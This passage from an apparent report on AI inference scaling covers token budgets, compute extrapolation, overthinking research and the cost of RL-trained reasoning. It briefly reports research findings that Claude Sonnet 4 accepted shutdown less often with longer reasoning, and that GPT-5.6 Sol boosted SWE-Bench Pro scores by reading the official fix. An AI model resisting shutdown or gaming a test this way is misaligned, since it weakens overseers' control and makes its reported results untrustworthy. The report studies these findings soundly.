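|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | Within the usual budget, for every model |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | Well past the usual budget |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | Well past the usual budget |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | No published figure | 10 million | Still rising at ten times the usual budget |
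| AISI's short hacking tasks | 2.5 million | 50 million | About 8% of tasks needed more than 10 million |
| The Last Ones, a simulated network attack | No published figure | 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million |

These totals include the text a model reads as well as what it writes, so multiplying them by the price of output tokens would overstate the cost.

AISI attributes the difference between HealthBench and the other benchmarks to feedback. An agent can run its code or try an attack and learn from the failure, but it has no comparable way to find out that its medical advice is incomplete. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was right. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, another software test. Part of the measured gain therefore depends on an answer key,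 which someone with a new question does not have.

They also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on the medical and expert questions, where each attempt is self-contained, and worst when an agent had to build something in a computer environment, because every new attempt starts from nothing.

Curves for agents rise so smoothly partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Each increase in the budget therefore lets agents complete slightly longer tasks. On the short hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Redwood Research's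 *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this with using more tokens on the same task. An agent that uses ten times the tokens to do ten times the work is just as efficient.

The curves also rise further for newer models. In earlier work with the security company Irregular, AISI reported that larger budgets used to raise costs with little benefit, because agents lost track of what they had done and did not recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

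Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the study of training compute thresholds during a fellowship at MIRI, found plateaus among the models released in every half-year, though newer models generally reached them at larger budgets. The study's curves connect different models at whatever lengths they used, so they do not show how any one model would perform with more tokens. Comparing two OpenAI models released together gives cleaner evidence. The larger model, trained with nine times as much compute, gained about five times as much per extra token on a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents.

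### Thinking beyond the range of training

These measurements don't show why newer models can use so many more tokens. Their developers may have trained them on longer tasks, or the models may have learned to keep making progress at lengths that were rare or absent in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls the second possibility compute extrapolation.

As Tillman defines it, a model shows compute extrapolation if, with the same method, it keeps improving when it uses more than $N$ compute on a task. $N$ is the level at which 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. Tillman uses this level instead of the most compute used on any training task because one unusual task could set that maximum, and a model learns little from a single task.

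Two numbers describe how well it does so. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which improvement stops. The slope compares progress beyond $N$ with the trend before it. If $f(C)$ is a curve fitted to the scores up to $N$ and then extended, the slope $s$ at a larger budget $C$ is the number that satisfies

$$\text{score}(C)=f(N)+s\,\bigl[f(C)-f(N)\bigr].$$

Suppose a model scores 50% at $N$ and has been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The extended curve reaches 70% at $100N$. If the model scores 60% there, it has gained half the 20 points the curve predicts, so its slope is 0.5. If it gets no better after that, its ceiling is 100. A slope of 0 means that compute beyond $N$ doesn't improve the score.

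Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had almost no ability of this sort, and that laboratories began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Mathematics and hacking are the most likely fields, because a model can recognise partial progress in them. In many cases, Tillman expects the ceiling to be between a thousand and a million times $N$, or expects no ceiling at all. If so, an evaluator with an ordinary budget could easily miss a dangerous ability that a user with a larger budget would find.

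AISI's finding about models released since November 2025 fits this timing, but it also fits the other explanation. Two models could have identical test curves, both improving steadily up to 20 million tokens, even if one trained on tasks of up to 20 million tokens and the other on tasks of up to 500,000. The first would show no extrapolation, while the second would have a ceiling of at least 40 times its training length. Only the developers know $N$, and Tillman acknowledges that people outside the laboratories mostly can't see the difference.

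In one small case, Snell and colleagues trained a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, then let it revise its answer as many as 64 times. Its accuracy kept rising after the fourth revision. The software showed it only the four most recent answers, so its input at each step was no longer than in training, even though the full sequence was far longer. Compaction similarly limits how much an agent sees at each step, and may be part of how newer models keep going.

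### 130 billion tokens for one proof

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the largest published example of spending on a single question. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set agents running an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and on some easier problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

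A group of nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them this result. Its staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. In 88 hours on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

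That is roughly 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 per second without a break. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce the combined output of all the agents. If each agent had kept a history of 100,000 tokens in a model like the one in the memory example, the caches alone would have used about 250 terabytes, enough to fill about 3,000 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

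OpenAI executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, its best released model at the time. At the same price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, or about $5,300 per agent per month, which is between the two figures for Steinberger's coding agents. A headline reproduced in AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* puts the cost above $40 million without giving a calculation. That would require a price of more than $300 per million tokens, six times that of GPT-6 Astra. The $6.5 million estimate is more plausible, though it leaves out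 the text the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

OpenAI spent part of the money finding out which problem it could solve. It began after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later connected those rumours to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took its direction from that work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw it. Willison suggests that just knowing a solution exists could now prompt millions of dollars of spending to find it first.

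The run is also the best public evidence for compute extrapolation. A training group of 16 attempts at this scale would take about 2 trillion tokens, or $100 million at the price above, for one problem. OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained the model on many tasks of that size. But training may well have included attempts with 13 million tokens per agent, in which case the extrapolation was in the number of agents. Staff also contributed to the result by moving agents between problems and passing ideas between groups. OpenAI has not published a run on the same problem with fewer agents, so there is no way to calculate how much adding agents helps, or to tell whether 1,000 would have been enough.

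## When does longer thinking make answers worse?

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning past the point where it helps. The model may spend thousands of tokens on an easy question and answer it correctly, which only wastes money, or it may find the right answer, keep going and finish with a wrong one.

Longer thinking about a simple question can add cost without improving the answer, or it can lead to a wrong answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, and that according to a friend's riddle there was a 61% probability of these being a Red Delicious and a Navel, then asked how many fruits there were. At $10 per million tokens, a model that answers 2 in 50 tokens costs a twentieth of a cent, while one that reasons about the 61% for 5,000 tokens before giving the same answer costs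 5 cents. In some chains of thought that Gema and colleagues read, the model began with the probability, reached the simple answer, then returned to the probability and got the question wrong.

Reasoning models' tendency to write far more than easy questions need is well documented. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that write tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain. Some keep reasoning even after the user tells them to answer directly or gives them the correct answer.

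### Four kinds of task

Gema and colleagues looked for questions that models answer worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine models: three from Anthropic's Claude family, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. There were four kinds of task. The first was counting questions whose answer was always 2, with one to five distractors that were either mathematical statements or snippets of Python code. In the second, models predicted students' grades from their habits, some of which have little to do with grades. The third was logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives where or does which job. The fourth was 15 questionnaires about safety, with questions such as whether the model minds being shut down.

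The team varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the first, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use every token or, for OpenAI's models, set the effort to low, medium or high. In the second, they did not control the length, but collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

| Task | Longer reasoning on request | Longer reasoning by the model's own choice |
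|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Claude models got worse (Opus 4 from nearly 100% to 85–90%), OpenAI models did not | Claude and open models got worse (R1 from 70% to 30% with five distractors) |
| Counting, Python distractors | Claude models got worse (Opus 4 to about 80%), OpenAI models improved | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got worse, most others changed little |
| Predicting grades | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 got worse, Qwen3-32B improved | Mostly no clear trend |
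| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini improved, the rest showed no clear trend | All nine got worse |

Gema and colleagues distinguish five failures behind these results, including two kinds of distraction. Irrelevant details distracted Claude models. OpenAI's models mostly ignored such details but were misled by familiar wording. One question mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. On questions like this, o3 tried to solve the paradox they resembled, and it did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

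As models reasoned for longer in the grades task, they moved from a sensible assumption to one that was only plausible. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but Claude Opus 4's predictions came to depend more on sleep and stress. Putting 8 or 16 worked examples in the prompt corrected this in every model except o3-mini. In the longest answers to the logic puzzles, models tried one arrangement after another and second-guessed sound deductions.

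The fifth failure concerns safety. With more reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47%. The model often added that it could not tell whether its reluctance was real. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and barely changed for R1. Most of the other questionnaires showed no clear trend.

The team had to design its tasks carefully to get these declines. Scores didn't fall on ordinary school arithmetic, and distractors about philosophy or psychology lowered them by at most about two points. So the results show that longer reasoning can do harm, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

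### Does length cause the errors?

A confused model is likely both to write more and to answer wrongly, so long answers can be worse even if length does no harm. Suppose a model gets confused in 10% of its attempts, and that those attempts are all wrong and unusually long while the rest are right. The longest of five answers is then wrong whenever at least one of the five is confused, which happens 41% of the time. The shortest is wrong only if all five are confused, which happens once in 100,000 questions. The longest answers would be far less accurate even though length caused none of the errors. This problem remains when comparing answers to the same question, even though doing so removes differences in difficulty between questions.

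The results for reasoning on request are much more reliable. Every question gets the same budget, and each score averages all the answers under that budget, so a tendency to get confused would lower every score equally. Claude's decline on the counting tasks is therefore a real effect of asking for more reasoning. On the mathematical version, its accuracy also fell when the prompt said that it need not use the whole budget, so the decline there does not depend on an order to use every token, which might have pushed the model to find a use for the 61%.

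R1's fall from 70% to 30% has no such support, because the fall did not appear when the team set the reasoning budget. On the logic puzzles, the three Claude models and o3-mini improved when the team asked for more reasoning, but their longest answers were their worst when they chose the length themselves. The models' confusion probably explains much of that decline.

### Why accuracy might rise and then fall

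Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, prolonged reasoning with budget forcing, adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. They used three small models (1.5 to 8 billion weights) trained on R1's solutions. On school arithmetic problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its usual 385 tokens, 87.3% with 1,100 and 70.3% with 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell with the other models and tests.

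Their explanation is that longer reasoning makes the answers more scattered. In their simplified model, an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the best answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $V$ is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2V}\right).$$

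This is highest when $V=d^2$. For example, with $d=3$ and a reward curve with a variance of 1, the average reward is 0.030 when the variance of the answers is 1, because nearly all the answers miss on the same side. When the variance of the answers is 8, more of them land near the target and the average reward rises to 0.081. At 35, they are spread too widely and it falls to 0.059. The model gets no better at finding the answer as the variance increases, so Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

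They also sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and used entropy to measure how much those answers varied. On the arithmetic problems, the entropy of the smallest model's answers rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136.

The theory explains the fall in score better than the early rise. When the model's answers already centre on the right one, $d$ is zero and any extra scatter lowers the reward. A model that scores 82% is in that position on most questions, so more scatter should lower its score from the start. The early gain of five points probably comes at least partly from the model correcting mistakes. The word "Wait" may also lead a model to drop a good answer, because it implies that something is wrong.

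*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is that errors accumulate. If each reasoning step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 20 steps contain no error 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%. Research on this explanation also finds that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. The second explanation, which the paper favours, is that the model's attention cannot keep track of so much text.

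Ghosal and colleagues then used a similar number of tokens for separate attempts and took the most common answer. About 16,000 tokens are enough for some 40 attempts of the usual length. For the smallest model on arithmetic, voting raised accuracy by 10.1 points, while one prolonged chain lowered it by 11.8. This is strong evidence against forcing a small model to continue, but weaker evidence against long reasoning in models trained for it.

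### Abandoning a right answer

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (*When More Thinking Hurts*, 2026) tracked individual answers as the token budget grew from 500 to 16,000. They tested s1-32B and a 32-billion-weight version of R1 on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. The R1 model at first gained 3.2 percentage points per 500 extra tokens, but only 0.1 per 500 between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

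That drop is half a problem out of 60, too small to prove much. Their count of changed answers is even less reliable. From 12,000 tokens onwards, it lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, which would imply a net loss of 55 problems. The accuracy figures rule that out. The decline is somewhat clearer on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where the R1 model's score fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

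Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer later became wrong. In 54 of them, the model had explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it had the correct total of 220 after 4,000 tokens, then concluded that it had counted some cases twice and changed the total to 198. In 16 others, it tried another valid method and made an arithmetic error, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive.

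The best reasoning length depended heavily on problem difficulty. On the MATH benchmark, answers were best with about 1,000 tokens at the easiest of five difficulty levels and about 7,500 at the hardest, so no single limit suits both.

### Does it still happen in 2026?

All of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small. Researchers cannot repeat part of Gema and colleagues' work on the newest Claude models, because Anthropic no longer lets users turn off thinking on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. Newer tests mostly compare effort settings, which let users choose roughly how much work a model does.

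In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2026 on mathematics, science and two kinds of agent task. Accuracy mostly rose with effort. On AIME 2026, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 72.3% at low effort to 97.3% at extra-high. But accuracy sometimes fell at the highest settings. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, solved 80.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench at high effort and 73.0% at maximum. Every model also failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest. On another software test, however, with four runs per task, such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance.

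Some of the gains from longer thinking came from looking up the solution. On SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the official fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. With the history removed and internet access restricted, the model scored 59.1% at both settings.

In other tests, performance levels off as models think longer. In *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, GPT-5.5 improved with effort up to the high setting and then levelled off. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, which tests how well models tell apart the senses of English words, reports that GPT-5.5 gained only 0.6 points between its lowest and highest settings and Grok 4.3 lost 0.2, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3.

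Clear declines are rarer. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of computer use, four of ten models improved between low and high effort, five showed no significant change, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 10.5 points. At high effort, Gemini failed 63 tasks it had passed at low effort and passed none it had failed, which chance cannot explain. The steady decline of Claude Opus in *Reveree* (2026), a test of reverse-engineering programs, is weaker evidence. Its scores of 0.517, 0.483 and 0.448 would fit 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, in which case each drop is a single success.

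Time limits can also hide the value of extra thinking. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair neural networks with planted faults and found that reasoning effort had no consistent effect. But the agents normally had only 25 minutes per problem. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% of the lost performance in that time and 83% in two hours. An agent that thinks longer before each step has less time to act, so a flat or falling score under a tight limit doesn't necessarily mean its judgement has got worse. *CLASHarness* similarly limits each task to 20 steps.

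At the settings their makers offer, most strong models of 2026 therefore do not show the general decline that Ghosal and colleagues found in small models. This fits the earlier finding that recent agents can make good use of much larger budgets. Some models still get worse on particular tasks.

### What the extra tokens cost

Models still waste effort on tasks they could solve with less. Sun and colleagues looked separately at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where extra effort could not have added a success. On such tasks in Terminal-Bench, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied Claude Sonnet 5's average cost by 3.04. On those in the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. The model made 28.4 calls instead of 14.7, and each call reprocessed the growing history. Much of the extra work was checking. In a sample of Terminal-Bench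 tasks, Sonnet 5 made 12.3 checks instead of 6.6 on those it passed at both settings.

Suppose a question normally takes 2,000 tokens, and a higher setting raises that to 6,000 while accuracy stays at 90%. At $10 per million tokens, the cost per question rises from 2 cents to 6, and the cost per right answer from 2.2 cents to 6.7. The extra 4 cents per question, two thirds of the new cost, doesn't improve accuracy. The laboratory in the earlier example, with a billion questions a day, would waste $40 million a day, or $4.8 billion over four months.

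The user also waits 40 seconds for the extra 4,000 tokens, at 100 tokens per second. Sun and colleagues value waiting time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, the wait costs 37 cents, about nine times the price of the tokens. This overstates the loss for anyone who does something else in the meantime.

A small gain in accuracy can make longer thinking worth its cost. If tripling the tokens adds one percentage point, the extra 4 cents is worth spending when a right answer is worth more than $4, ignoring the wait. A right answer to the fruit question is unlikely to be worth that much, but one about a fault in a company's software easily is. But users rarely know in advance which questions need the extra thinking, and they can't tell from a right answer whether they needed to pay for it.

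### Ways to stop sooner

Developers can discourage long answers during RL. The simplest way is to subtract a small amount for each token:

$$\text{reward}=\text{correct}-\lambda\times\text{tokens},$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, a right answer scores 0.98 after 2,000 tokens and 0.80 after 20,000, so training favours the shorter one. The danger lies in problems that the model cannot yet solve. When all sixteen attempts fail, their scores now differ only in length, and the model learns to give up quickly.

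In practice, developers use more refined penalties. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers penalised only attempts that exceeded a budget for the problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a per-token penalty tied to an effort value. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with different length penalties. Sun and colleagues measured the finished settings, not the penalties, so their results do not show how much the penalties save.

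A stopping rule can be applied to a model after training. For the R1 model that Zhou and colleagues tested, a fixed limit of 6,000 tokens instead of 12,000 would lower its AIME score by 5.6 points. They did better with software that stops the reasoning when it detects signs of trouble, such as hesitant phrases, changing answers and falling confidence. This kept 97% of the peak accuracy, a loss of about 1.7 points, with 60% of the compute.

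A perfect stopping rule could save more tokens. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) examines six open models that used 8,281 thinking tokens on average. About 64% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy ended 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. These figures overstate the achievable gains, because the peak is known only in hindsight and because the highest of many noisy measurements looks like a peak even when accuracy is flat.

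Effort settings let users choose how much a model thinks. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, which already gives most of the gain, and warns that the maximum setting can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort. At low effort, Claude models can skip thinking on simple problems.

Lowering the reasoning effort saves money but usually yields fewer correct answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench, low effort cut the cost of tasks it could always solve by 60% compared with extra-high, but the share of all tasks solved fell from 82.0% to 76.4%. Turning reasoning off can make agents more expensive. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

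Switching models may save more money than changing the reasoning effort. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can identify what words such as "this" refer to. Gemini 3 Pro at low effort scored 0.965 at 0.3 cents per trial, while GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort scored 0.942 at 5.6 cents. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly lower at high effort than at low effort.

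Sun and colleagues let the models choose a setting from the task description, so that easy questions would get a low setting and hard ones a high setting, but the choices were not consistently better than random ones. It worked better to start every task at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if a check showed that the answer was wrong. Compared with always using the highest setting, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, with at least as many problems solved. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models solved more tasks, but four of them cost more, DeepSeek's V4 Flash by 88%.

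The comparison favours the retry method, which gets a second attempt after a failure while the fixed setting gets none. The retry method also needs a way to recognise wrong answers. Software tests can do that for code, but for the science questions the comparison used the answer key.

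## Does progress by reinforcement learning keep raising the cost per question?

A model trained to reason with RL usually writes much more than the model it came from, and users pay for the extra tokens every time they ask a question. Toby Ord argues that RL makes a model somewhat better at a given answer length, but mainly makes very long chains of thought worth paying for. If so, most of RL's benefit comes with a recurring cost, on top of the one-off cost of training.

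### Splitting the gain

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tested the idea by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the same model before RL. Anthropic has not identified that earlier model, so Ord assumed it was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, often called Sonnet 3.6.

Epoch AI had run Sonnet 3.7 with several thinking budgets. When the scores are plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens, they lie close to a straight line, and the older model lies slightly below it. Ord counts this vertical gap as the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the improvement, up to the score with the longest chains of thought, comes only with more tokens.

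| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. If a short answer takes 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, the short answer costs half a cent and the longest costs 15 cents. The user gets the first 6 points of improvement at no extra charge and pays an extra 14.5 cents per question for the other 28.

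Ord points out that the 92% is partly an artefact of drawing a straight line close to the bottom of the scale, where the real curve must bend. An S-shaped curve gives RL a larger share, though still much the smaller of the two. The guess about the base model matters less. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model than Sonnet 3.6, part of the gap comes from that better start, and RL's share is smaller.

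Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They compared the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off. Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their figure for RL includes some benefit from longer answers.

The percentages are a better guide to cost than to what caused the improvement. Nobody gave the older model 30 times as many tokens, and without RL it might have gained little from them. A calculation that added the tokens first and RL second could therefore attribute most of the improvement to RL. Ord adds RL first, which is the right order for costs, because a user who won't pay for the extra tokens gets only the 6 points. The evidence comes from one pair of models from one company, tested on three benchmarks.

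### Two slopes on one chart

Later reasoning models had far more RL than Sonnet 3.7. To estimate what that buys, Ord went back to the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold step was therefore worth 30 points in inference and 16.5 in RL. Gaining 60 points through RL would take $60/16.5\approx3.6$ steps, or

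$$10^{60/16.5}\approx4{,}300$$

times the compute. Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, which makes it four steps and gives the much-quoted figure of 10,000.

Small errors in reading the chart change this number a lot. It would be about 1,750 if the RL line ran from 31% to 68%, and about 13,700 if it ran from 35% to 64%.

Ord found some support in later charts. One from the launch of o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, though part of that curve covers o1's training. With about ten times as much RL as o1, o3 matched o1's performance using a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. That would also fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not said how much it had.

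A shallower slope doesn't by itself make RL the worse purchase, because the two multiply different bills. Suppose the RL run costs $R$ and answering questions costs $I$ over the model's life. By Ord's rule, ten times the RL is worth the same as three times the tokens. The extra RL costs $9R$ and the extra tokens cost $2I$, so RL is cheaper as long as

$$R<\tfrac{2}{9}\,I.$$

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. If $I$ is that amount, tripling the tokens would add $17.6 billion. Raising an RL budget from $200 million to $2 billion would add only $1.8 billion, but raising it again to $20 billion would add $18 billion, slightly more than tripling the tokens would.

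Ord describes the same turning point in terms of total training compute. If RL uses $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}.$$

At $r=1\%$, the total rises by only 9%. When RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as an xAI chart suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the total rises 5.5-fold. In October 2025, Ord concluded that another tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be feasible, and would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The November version of the argument allows for a hundredfold increase.

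Beyond that point, the compute required becomes impractical. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. By two older estimates, one such step is equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute, which under Ord's rule would take a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the original and using five years of the world's electricity. The unrounded slope lowers the multiple from a million to about 285,000, which is still impractical.

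### Thin data and better methods

Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in February 2026 and agrees with much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough thinking, more thinking often seems to use compute more efficiently than more RL. RL also lets models solve harder tasks, but these tend to need more steps, and RL does not seem to fit more steps into each token. Denain even suggests that Ord underrates inference, since the estimates mostly cover longer reasoning and leave out repeated attempts.

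Denain trusts the figure of 10,000 much less, because it comes from a handful of points on a chart from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the horizontal axis. OpenAI later released a version labelled with relative compute, which Ord reproduces and which confirms the factor of 100 on both axes, so the objection is only partly right. OpenAI has still not disclosed the absolute amounts of compute or any details of the training that might have affected the slope.

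The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. Doubling the slope on the o1 chart would give 33 points per tenfold increase in compute. The 60 points would then take 66 times the compute instead of 4,300, and RL would scale slightly better than inference. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI has achieved such a slope. It had little reason to economise on RL when RL was a small part of the training bill, but it has a strong reason now that RL's share has grown. Even with a steeper slope, performance would still reach a ceiling of the kind Khatri and colleagues measured.

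Denain's other reply is that the first model to reach a given level of ability may be expensive to use, but the price of that level then falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but over eight months that is a rate of about fivefold a year.

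The cost of a given task falls for several reasons. Developers train small models on the answers of large ones, newer chips cost less per operation, and software gets better at compressing the key-value cache or moving it out of the chip's scarce memory. Models have also become less verbose, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Denain estimates the overall fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

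The fall in cost per question could slow down. Below some size, a model may be unable to be a capable general agent no matter how it was trained. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks don't detect.

### Has pretraining stalled?

Ord's pessimism also depends on the assumption that pretraining had stopped growing by late 2024. If that is true and RL is nearly exhausted, longer reasoning is the only way left to turn more compute into better answers.

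The premise that progress comes from reinforcement learning looks reasonable for OpenAI in 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, the company went 18 months without a new base model in its main line.

It fits 2026 less well. DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, had 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which took about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations by the usual rule. V4-Pro took about $10^{25}$, three times as much. That increase is far smaller than the hundredfold steps between the early GPT models, and DeepSeek may only have been catching up, since Ord estimates that pretraining leading models in 2025 also took about $10^{25}$ operations. Another sign, which Denain notes, is that models are rapidly getting better at problems they must solve without writing out any reasoning. This improvement does not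 seem to come from RL and may come from larger models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their pretraining compute, so the premise is untested for the strongest models. But even moderate growth in pretraining compute would weaken Ord's forecast, because pretraining makes RL work better. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, each tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance more when the base model had been trained on more text. Ord's slopes come from models that probably shared one base model, and RL on a better base could produce a steeper slope.

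### What the price studies measure

Three studies from 2026 estimate how fast the price is falling. Their headline rates range from less than twofold to 13-fold a year, but the studies measure different things.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In the summary by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. (They call it o3, but the date is that of the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall.

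Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also calculate the cost of running a whole benchmark, using the prices of the cheapest providers between April 2024 and November 2025. They keep only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and fit

$$\log(\text{cost})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score})+\beta_2 t,$$

where the logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and $\beta_2$ gives the change over time at a fixed score. They summarise the result as a five- to tenfold fall each year.

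Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds something closer to an official price index. Statistical agencies often follow the price of the same product from month to month, which works badly here because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price. Following the same models, Zhu finds a fall of only 7% a year. The main index instead estimates each model's capability $\theta$ from 4,605 benchmark scores and fits

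$$\log p=\alpha+\beta\theta+\delta_t,$$

where $p$ is the list price per token and $\delta_t$ is the price level in month $t$ after allowing for capability. That level fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
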